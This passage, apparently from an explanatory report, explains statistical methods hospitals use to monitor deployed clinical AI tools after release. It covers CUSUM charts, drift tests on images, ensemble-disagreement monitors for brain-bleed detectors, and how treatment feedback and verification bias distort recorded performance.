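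At a miss rate of 10%, the score falls by an average of 0.037 per positive case until it reaches its floor. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044, per positive case. It therefore reaches the alarm limit of 3 after roughly 68 positive cases (3 / 0.044), or about 3,400 scans if 2% of scans show a bleed.

The estimate is a little pessimistic because it ignores the effect of the floor. The table shows the averages from a fuller calculation that includes the floor and starts the score at zero.

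| Alarm limit | Delay after the miss rate doubles | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 positive cases (1,600 scans) | 184 positive cases (9,200 scans) |
| 3 | 53 positive cases (2,650 scans) | 630 positive cases (31,500 scans) |
| 4 | 73 positive cases (3,650 scans) | 1,700 positive cases (85,000 scans) |

Lowering the limit from 3 to 2 triggers the alarm about 21 positive cases sooner but makes false alarms more than three times as frequent. At 30 bleeds a month, the hospital would learn of a real doubling about three weeks sooner but would get a false alarm every six months instead of every 21 months. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a missed bleed harms a patient and how much work an investigation takes. In general, each step up in the limit adds a fairly constant amount to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms, so a somewhat higher limit is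 often worth the extra delay.

The weights also determine how large a decline the chart detects quickly. If the miss rate rises only to 15%, the same chart with a limit of 3 takes about 120 positive cases on average to signal. A hospital that wants to catch a rise to 15% should build the chart for that rate, though the chart will then react more slowly to larger rises.

Medicine used CUSUM charts to monitor patient outcomes before it used them to monitor AI. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked newborns with a low Apgar score (a rating of a baby's condition) five minutes after birth. They took their baseline from births in 2001 to 2004, monitored births in 2005, and built the chart to detect a 50% rise or a 50% fall in the odds of a low score. They monitored births to first-time mothers separately.

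A chart can also account for differences between patients by adjusting the weight of each case for its risk. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes a free software package, gives an example of this that tests for a doubling of the odds of failure at one simulated hospital. A chart for an AI system could similarly count a miss on an obvious bleed more heavily than a miss on a faint one.

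An alarm limit that works at one hospital may not suit another. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) point out in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that the results depend on a hospital's volume and its usual failure rate. At a hospital with three bleeds a month, the chart in the table would take about 18 months to detect a doubling. A vendor that supplies the same limit to all its customers therefore protects some much better than others.

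The same calculation works for crashes, with miles in place of patients. If Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles doubled, a chart with a limit of 3 would take roughly 12 million miles to raise an alarm. For crashes with a serious injury or death, which occur at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, detecting the same doubling would take nearly 800 million miles, so very rare events need other methods.

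### Tests that allow constant checking

Every CUSUM chart eventually gives a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted a guaranteed limit on the probability of ever raising one, however long the monitoring lasts and however often staff check the results.

One method compares a cautious upper estimate of the model's error rate before release with a cautious lower estimate of its error rate since release. The lower estimate is calculated to hold at all times simultaneously, rather than only on one chosen date. The hospital raises an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds the upper estimate by more than the tolerated margin.

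Such a guarantee can be explained by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets part of their money on each case being an error, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly the tolerated rate. If the true rate is no higher than that, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. A hospital that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds on this idea and runs a separate test for each candidate operating threshold. Staff could then see which thresholds had become unreliable, which is more useful than learning only that the current one has.

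Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones, allowing the error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points. Of the distortions they report, only moving the digit off-centre consistently pushed errors past that limit. This distortion is arguably the mildest to a human eye, so staff judging the images by eye could easily have worried about the wrong one.

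The guarantee makes late declines slow to detect. When performance may drift, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test rejects. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but the average time to a false alarm is still at least one divided by the error level of each test, or 20 cases at 5%.

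The CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 has nearly the same formal guarantee, an average of at least 20 positive cases between false alarms. In the worked example, the average was 630. Worst-case bounds like this can be far from what a hospital would experience, so it makes sense to simulate a chart on local data before choosing its limit.

### What to measure

Only patients who have the disease add data to a chart of missed cases. At 2% prevalence, a chart of false positives draws on 49 times as many patients, so it can show a decline much sooner. In Grampian, Mia's recall rate jumped after a software upgrade, and most of the extra recalls were women without cancer. A fault that only made the AI miss cancers would have taken far longer to detect.

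AUC is a poor choice for detecting a decline quickly because it compares patients with each other, so a hospital has to collect a batch of cases before it can calculate a value. It also would not have shown the loss of calibration in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*. Calibration is easier to follow case by case, since the hospital can add up the events that occurred and subtract the number that the model predicted.

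Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, measured how much the choice matters. They simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and compared CUSUM charts for three standards:

- The average share of correct predictions, among patients flagged and among those not flagged, stays above a minimum.
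- The same shares stay above a minimum in each of several named groups.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any group.

At patient 500, the simulated true risk rose by 10% or 20%, in everyone or in only part of the population, which made the model's predictions worse. Every chart was set to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. After correction for the effect of treatment, the chart for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful across the 12 scenarios, and its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients.

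That chart's score doesn't correspond to any figure a doctor would recognise, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start. The ranking comes from simulations of one kind of model, and the people who proposed the comparison designed those simulations. Still, the ranking fits what happened in real hospitals, where calibration usually worsened first.

A drop in any of these measures could come from covariate shift or concept drift. Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe charts that can distinguish the two. For each date when the change could have happened, the hospital refits the model to the cases since then and compares the refitted model with the original. A large difference points to concept drift. A neural network is too complex for the standard version of this method, but a hospital can apply the method to a simple formula that corrects the network's probabilities.

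### Subgroups and many monitors at once

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose one in ten patients with a bleed belongs to a group in which the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The overall miss rate rises only to 12%, and the CUSUM chart built to detect a miss rate of 20% still drifts downwards on average. A separate chart for that group would need roughly 24 patients with a bleed to detect the rise, which would take about eight months at three patients a month.

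Separate charts for many groups and measures bring back the problem of repeated testing. If a hospital runs 100 independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, it will get at least one false alarm in 63% of months.

An evaluator can divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the monitors. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which develops tests for finding groups that report unusually many harms, shows that this adds only modestly to the time before an alarm when the tests are sequential. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the same correction substantially weakened detection, but they were dividing the error among an endless series of looks at the data rather than a fixed number of groups. For a CUSUM chart, making false alarms 20 times rarer requires raising the limit by about 3, because e³ is about 20.

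Whether the added delay is modest depends on how many patients a group has. Raising the limit from 3 to 6 increases the average delay in detecting a doubled miss rate from 53 positive cases to nearly 120. In a group with three positive cases a month, nearly 120 cases take more than three years to accumulate. A hospital with groups this small may be better off with fewer groups, more false alarms, or data pooled with other hospitals. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. That is a reasonable standard if staff have time to investigate a few false alarms.

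Monitoring by subgroup assumes that someone has named the right groups. In one setting simulated by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, the decline occurred in a group that did not match the one on the chart, and they warn that a subgroup chart's power to detect a decline depends on how much the two groups overlap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searches for groups automatically. Its method needs only the tool's outputs and a description that a separate model extracts from each case, and in the paper's experiments it always divides the cases into 15 groups. Some of these groups will look bad by chance, so a maker needs new cases to confirm any finding.

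Dolin and colleagues suggest another method, which does not require naming groups. They mark each prediction as correct or incorrect and test whether the joint distribution of patient features and correctness has changed. This can reveal a failure confined to some patients even when average accuracy stays the same. But the joint distribution also changes when more young patients arrive, even if the tool's accuracy within each age group is unchanged, so the test can raise the alarms about harmless changes that the tolerated margin was meant to prevent.

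### When the labels arrive late

A chart can't use a case until the correct answer is known, so any delay in getting answers adds to the time needed to detect a decline. The hospital with 30 bleeds a month needs just under two months to detect a doubled miss rate if it learns each answer the same day. If the answers took a year, it would need almost 14 months and would see 360 more patients with bleeds before it detected the change.

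*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector for a mental health model with different delays in receiving the labels. The detector raised an alarm when the model's positive predictive value dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of the simulation, and with labels a month late, it never came. However, a month was 18 steps and the simulation ended after 20, so a longer run might well have produced a late alarm.

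Delay can also bias the count. A bleed that the tool catches may get its label within the hour, while a missed one may not be found until the patient returns days later. The tool's performance in the most recent weeks then looks better than it was. One safeguard is to leave each week's patients off the chart until nearly all their labels have had time to arrive, but this further delays the detection of a decline.

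Some outcomes have a substitute that can be observed sooner. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts survival to day five. They argue that the substitute doesn't have to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. That seems right, provided that whatever worsens the 30-day predictions also affects the five-day ones. A change in follow-up care after the first week, for example, could worsen the 30-day predictions without affecting the five-day ones.

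When labels are expensive rather than late, a hospital can choose which cases to label. Dolin and colleagues suggest starting with the cases the model is least certain about, since errors tend to concentrate there. A miss rate calculated from those cases alone would be too high, so the analysis has to correct for how staff chose them.

### Trials on clinical data

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated a warning system for low blood pressure whose inputs and outcomes changed at patient 30. With the false-alarm rate of each chart set at 5%, the alarm came at patient 35. The delay was short because the simulated change was large, so the result is little guide to how quickly these methods would detect the gradual declines that hospitals have recorded. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, concludes that direct evidence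 on live monitoring is still limited.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few live trials, carried out in Amsterdam. The team monitored a model that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. The model ran in shadow mode from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 emergency visits. Each month the team plotted its AUC and its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

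The AUC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, the Brier score averaged 0.10, and neither crossed its limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital did go outside its limits, probably because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. The model's performance apparently held steady despite this change in patients, and the team concluded that the model needed no recalibration.

The conclusion may be right, but the charts could have revealed only a large decline. About 34 of the hospital's roughly 250 monthly visits produced a positive culture. With so few positives, chance alone moves a monthly AUC by about 0.05, so limits at three standard deviations lie near 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, most months would still have passed without an alarm. The team also calculated its limits from the same 12 months it was judging, so a fault present all year would have widened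 or shifted the limits instead of pushing points outside them. Pooling three months into each point would narrow the limits to about 0.70 and 0.86 but leave only four points a year.

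## How is a decline detected before the correct answers arrive?

A hospital may wait months for labels, but it has the scans, the patients' records and the AI's outputs the same day, and these are sometimes enough to detect a decline. In Grampian, counting Mia's recalls would have shown the effect of the mammography machines' new software within about 100 women, since 30 recalls would almost never happen by chance when 10 are expected.

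Most changes are hard to detect before the correct answers arrive. Researchers have tried comparing new inputs with old ones, estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence, and measuring how often several models disagree. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing answers, so it can miss a decline or raise a false alarm when that assumption is wrong.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

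The standard tool for a single number, such as a patient's age, is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At every age, it compares the share of earlier patients below that age with the share of recent patients below it, and takes the largest gap. If 40% of last year's patients were under 60, 50% of this month's are, and no other age has a larger gap, the result is 0.10. With 500 patients in each group, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.086 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 in each group, the limit is 0.19, and the test misses the same change.

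The test works less well on images. Even a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 50,000 numbers, and most of them change if the patient stands slightly to the left. Researchers therefore first pass each image through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of perhaps 500 or 1,000 numbers that summarises what the image shows. Images in which the network detects similar features get similar lists.

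To compare two sets of embeddings, they often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A formula called a kernel gives each pair of images a similarity, close to 1 for near-identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. Then:

MMD² = average similarity (old, old) + average similarity (new, new) − 2 × average similarity (old, new)

If the average similarity between pairs of images is 0.60 both within each set and across the two sets, the result is zero. If the average across the sets is 0.45 instead, the result is 0.30. To test whether 0.30 is unusual, a computer shuffles all the images into two random sets, recalculates, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. If nine of the shuffles give a value of 0.30 or more, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01.

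The hospital can run the same test on the model's outputs instead of on embeddings. The test then won't detect changes that don't affect the outputs, which can be an advantage or a drawback.

Such tests readily detect a change of equipment. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its drift test reacted most strongly to images from another manufacturer's machines, and the software's AUC also fell. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports that a control chart fed with 100 images a day detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's. Both changes are large, and a hospital would probably already know about them.

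### Did the tests notice COVID-19?

The pandemic let researchers test drift detection on a real shift with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that detects 14 findings. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on embeddings and outputs together detected the first wave with some delay, although the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

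Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. This is true but somewhat unfair, because performance tracking is meant to detect harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the labels could not show that the model had missed it. Even so, the alarm was useful because it came when someone needed to ask whether those 14 findings were still the right ones.

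A shift in images is only loosely tied to accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) followed chest X-rays in Massachusetts for 18 months and detected a shift when the pandemic arrived. But the model reading them became better at detecting lung opacity from May 2020, while its performance on one group of pleural findings rose and then dipped around June.

In one study of patient records, whether a test detected a shift depended on the length of the period it examined. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. An MMD test on the model's outputs found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it did find a shift in April 2020 when it used a 14-day window that moved forward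 a day at a time. When the team used the alarms to decide when to update the model, 1,000 hospital stays per test gave the best results.

Subasri and colleagues also found harmful shifts. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, the monitor detected a shift, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor did not detect a shift after a switch to a more sensitive troponin test.

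The number of cases a test needs depends heavily on what has changed. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new sample with X-rays of men only. With 500 images in each set, the test did not detect the change even when they replaced half the sample. With 4,000, it detected the change once they had replaced 40%. If half the patients were originally men, that raises the share from 50% to 70%. Counting the men in the records would reveal that increase within about 100 patients. For an increase in patients aged 18 to 35, replacing 5% of the sample was enough, and the researchers could not explain why this change was so much easier to detect. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so it should count the things it can name (age, sex, scanner, ward) directly and use embeddings to detect changes it can't name.

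### When an alarm means nothing for patients

More sensitive tests raise more alarms about changes that don't matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured this with two public chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and compared two sets of 200 images each time. A test on embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on five of the model's outputs did so in 52%. On undistorted images, both tests raised alarms only about as often as chance would.

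They then tested a harmless change. The last layer of each model turns an embedding of 1,024 numbers into 18 outputs, so the embedding can move in many directions without affecting any output. The team moved the embeddings in one such direction, and all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The embedding test still raised an alarm all six times, while the output test never did.

The best signal for a hospital to watch depends on which kind of decline it is worried about. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the Brier score would worsen, with a typical error less than half that of guessing the average harm each time. But for predicting a loss of AUC, a test on embeddings did best, and the change in average probability did worse than guessing the average loss.

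The distortions were artificial, and the two models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's own minimum of 0.75. The result of the harmless-change experiment doesn't depend on either limitation, because it follows from how the last layer works. Two somewhat better models also gave the same result.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An output of 0.9 is a prediction about the patient, and also an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. If a model calls a case positive above 50%, its accuracy can be estimated without labels:

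estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease for patient i, and n is the number of patients. If four patients have predictions of 95%, 80%, 30% and 10%, the model calls the first two positive and the others negative. Its chances of being right are then 95%, 80%, 70% and 90%, which average about 84%.

The same method can estimate sensitivity. The four probabilities add up to 2.15 expected cases of disease, and the two patients called positive account for 1.75 of them, so the estimated sensitivity is 81%.

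All of this assumes good calibration, which is usually the first property to deteriorate. At a calibration slope of 0.71, which Kopanitsa's ward system reached after six months, a prediction of 90% would be right only about 83% of the time, even if nothing else were wrong. For patients with that prediction, the formula would estimate an error rate of 10% when the true rate was about 17%.

Calibration can also fail when only the mix of patients changes. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for equal numbers of younger and older patients, whose true risks are 10% and 30%. On average, it is perfectly calibrated. If all the younger patients go elsewhere, the true risk among the remaining patients is 30%, but the model still predicts 20%. In the distortion experiments, Badea and colleagues found that calibration worsened in 38 of 60 combinations of model and distortion and improved in the other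 22, so a hospital can't assume that calibration will always change in the same direction.

### Disagreement among models: Stanford's monitor for brain bleeds

Commercial AI often gives hospitals a yes-or-no answer without a usable probability. The Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford, addresses this by running other models on the same scan. In the preprint *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested EMM on an FDA-cleared brain-bleed detector whose inner workings they could not see.

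They trained five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeds, using 18,370 head scans from a public competition. For each new scan, the five networks and the commercial tool all give a verdict. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the tool and turns the count into a confidence signal:

| Tool's verdict | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
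| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), recommends setting the tool's verdict aside and reading the scan in the conventional way when the signal is "less confidence". It also suggests a closer look or a second opinion.

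The test set was 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with a bleed. The published counts give this breakdown:

| Tool's verdict and the five networks | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, all agree | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed, at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed, all agree | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| No bleed, at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37% |

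Agreement helps indicate whether the tool is right. The tool was wrong on 35% of scans where at least one network disagreed, and on under 9% where all five agreed. This cleared tool also missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, which is a good reason to check such tools after purchase.

The third row is worrying because it shows 117 scans, about one in eleven of all the bleeds, in which the tool and all five networks missed the bleed. A radiologist who checked less carefully on seeing full agreement could miss these bleeds too. If each network erred on 20% of scans, independently of the other networks and the tool, all five would share about one in every 3,000 of the tool's mistakes, but they shared nearly one in four. The shared mistakes mostly involved very faint bleeds, or calcium deposits and tumours that look like blood, which are hard for any model trained on similar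 scans.

The study estimated the benefit at several levels of prevalence. Where 5% of scans show a bleed, the accuracy of the tool's "bleed" results rose from about 46% to about 63%, a relative increase of 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. At the same prevalence, the accuracy of its "no bleed" results rose by 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. In an outpatient clinic, warnings therefore look worthwhile for "bleed" results but probably not for "no bleed" results.

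These gains are measured against the tool working alone and assume that radiologists always read a flagged scan correctly. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so the study doesn't show how many more bleeds a department would find. The policy brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. The team didn't test the monitor on a decline over time. They propose tracking the agreement rate week by week, which seems sensible, but a new scanner might cause the tool and all five networks to make the same errors.

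Disagreement can also come from repeated runs of a single model design. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, ran five versions of a kidney-image model 50 times each, switching off random parts of the network every time. The uncertainty across those 250 predictions separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of about 0.84. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so this doesn't show that the method works after a shift.

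### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Several groups have tried to build alarms that go off only when a model's errors increase. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the first model's errors on old cases that have labels.
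2. Train the second model to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. Choose a cut-off on the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the old cases above it turn out to have small errors.
4. Track the share of new cases above the cut-off, and raise an alarm when a cautious estimate of it exceeds the old level by more than a set tolerance.

The second model doesn't need to predict the exact size of an error accurately, as long as it ranks most large errors above most small ones. In trials on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health survey data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the cut-off caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. The researchers had removed groups of cases from the training data so that the first model would do badly on them, which makes it easier to learn where errors lie. When Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on chest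 X-rays, their second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation, and the signal was a poor guide to harm. They don't regard this as a fair test of the original method.

The limit on false alarms also holds only if cases that look error-prone but are fine do not become more common. A hospital would need labels to check that.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, drop the assumption and pay for a few labels instead. Another model supplies stand-in labels for every case, and the real labels correct its mistakes:

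estimated error = error rate by stand-in labels, all unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by stand-in labels), labelled cases only

Suppose a tool's error rate, measured with stand-in labels, is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled scans. On 100 scans with real labels, the error rate is 12%, but the stand-in labels give 7%. They understate it by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the tool is 13%. This estimate is right on average however bad the stand-in labels are, though worse labels make it less precise.

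In one experiment, the team gradually added noise to photographs, with one real label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the real labels raised one at about step 800. A fully label-free method from 2025 never raised an alarm during the experiment. The 15 unlabelled images per step therefore reduced the number of real labels needed modestly, from about 800 to about 760. A better labelling model increases this reduction. In a second experiment, on a language model answering questions, the alarm came at about step 450 with the best labelling model and 509 with the weakest. Neither experiment used medical images.

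### A change that no label-free method can notice

A hypothetical model diagnoses a disease from one blood test. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have a high result, and the model gives each of them an 80% risk. The other 500 have a low result, and it gives each of them a 10% risk. Then a new guideline narrows the definition of the disease, which halves the number of diagnoses among patients with a high result.

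| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high result | 500 | 500 |
| High result and disease | 400 | 200 |
| Patients with a low result | 500 | 500 |
| Low result and disease | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 65% |

The blood results are the same as before, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects no change. The model's outputs, and therefore its confidence, are also the same, and five other models trained on the old patients would agree with it exactly as often as before.

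A more sophisticated method wouldn't help, because without labels every alarm is calculated from the inputs, directly or through a model's outputs. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after accuracy falls, the alarm is equally likely to go off in both periods. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting this 20-point fall.

Pure concept drift of this kind is an extreme case. A new disease usually changes the images as well as the right answers, and then a test on inputs can catch it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that label-free methods can detect more than covariate shift under further assumptions. For example, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the inputs typical of each class stay the same, and can then detect a change in how common each class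 is.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises alerts for 18% of patients when 10% have the disease. If the alert rate drops to 11.6%, the assumption implies that prevalence has fallen to 2%. But the alert rate would also drop to 11.6% if prevalence had stayed at 10% and the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 26%, meaning that it missed about three quarters of the sick patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* makes the same point about tests for covariate shift, which rely on the relation between inputs and answers staying the same. Hospitals usually can't verify that it has without testing it explicitly.

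### Which labels to buy

Since some declines can't be detected from the inputs, a hospital should always label a few randomly chosen cases, even when no monitor has raised an alarm. A small sample is enough to catch a large change. In the blood-test example, the hospital could check 20 randomly chosen patients with a high result and raise an alarm if 12 or fewer have the disease. That would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch the change about 98% of the time.

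A label-free alarm can then show where further labels would be most useful. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to trigger labelling, which is expensive. In the example of the falling alert rate, the most useful labels would come from patients without an alert. Among 50 of them, a hospital would expect to find about four with the disease if sensitivity had collapsed, and usually none if the disease had become rarer. Checking patients with an alert would be much less informative, because about 16% would have the disease in one case and 22% in the other.

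The random sample also has to match the current mix of patients. Suppose a tool is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital whose patients are 90% men labels the cases of 90 men and 10 women each month. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women but it keeps labelling the same number of cases from each sex, it will still measure 9.2%, while the true rate will have risen to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues argue that this is a reason to run input tests even where labels are available.

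Disagreement between models shows where mistakes are likely to be. On the Stanford scans, 100 labels chosen at random would reveal about 20 of the tool's errors. If the hospital instead took 80 from scans where at least one network disagreed and 20 from scans where all five agreed, it would find about 30. To estimate the overall error rate, it would weight the two groups by their shares of all scans, 45% and 55%, and the estimate would be nearly as precise as one from the random sample. The 20 labels from unanimous scans would reveal only one or two errors, but without them the hospital could not learn about bleeds that all six models miss.

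## Why can a hospital's own records give the wrong verdict on its AI?

Even complete records of patient outcomes can mislead a hospital about its AI once doctors act on the AI's predictions, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the illness.

Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients for septic shock, in which sepsis causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. It raises alerts for 200 patients, including 100 who will go into shock without treatment. Doctors can't tell which alerts are right, so they treat all 200 and prevent shock in 50 of the 100 who would have had it. Another 25 patients go into shock without an alert.

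| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then shock | 100 | 50 |
| Alert, no shock | 100 | 150 |
| No alert, then shock | 25 | 25 |
| No alert, no shock | 775 | 775 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 89% | 84% |

The predictions are equally good in both columns, but a control chart would probably raise an alarm anyway, and the cause would look like concept drift. A hospital that switched the tool off because of its records would have 50 more cases of shock per 1,000 patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective an AI is, the faster it will seem to deteriorate. If a better treatment saved 90 of the 100, for example, the recorded positive predictive value would drop to 5%.

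The records can also make a tool look better when it has stopped helping. If doctors grew tired of the alerts and ignored them all, the recorded positive predictive value would rise from 25% back to 50%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the problem with a published model in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They altered the data as if doctors had treated some of the flagged patients and prevented the bad outcome. The model's AUC dropped significantly, although its predictions had not changed. In a second simulation, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity and positive predictive value were about 40% and 65% below their true values, respectively. The share of patients without an alert who stayed well was unaffected, as in the table (97% in both columns), because the tool changed care only through its alerts.

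### Predictions that cause what they predict

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who were benefiting from it.

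In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

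Something like this could happen in practice. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

A change in AUC can't be interpreted without knowing who gained or lost treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors treated no one before and now treat the high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the model is helping. If they treated everyone before and now treat only patients with a good outlook, a rising AUC means the model is doing harm.

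They also prove, for this simple case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it is introduced is useless for treatment decisions. If using it had changed anyone's outcome, its old predictions would no longer fit. The result doesn't apply to a forecast of how many beds a hospital will need, which can be useful without changing what happens to any patient.

### Tests that only flagged patients get

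Some diagnoses are confirmed only in patients the AI flags, so the hospital's records leave out the cases it misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 170 patients, 80 of them correctly. If the hospital biopsies only those 170, its records show 80 cases and none that the tool missed, so the tool's recorded sensitivity is 100%. If the true sensitivity fell to 40%, the recorded figure would still be 100%, and the only sign of trouble would be a drop in diagnoses from 80 to 40.

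Statisticians call this verification bias, and they described it in ordinary diagnostic tests decades before it became a concern with AI. Hospitals can correct for it by testing a random sample of unflagged patients. Biopsies of one in ten of the 830 would find about two cases, which suggests about 20 were missed in all. Random testing is reasonable when it involves a blood test or a second reading of a scan, but few doctors would biopsy patients who have no sign of disease.

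A prediction can also influence the label itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom a readmission model rated as high-risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

A model can also learn to rely on what doctors already suspect. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the model learns to treat the order as a sign of sepsis. It will look accurate on old records, but its predictions may only repeat what doctors had already guessed, and it will become less accurate if the hospital starts testing lactate more widely.

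### The Epic sepsis model

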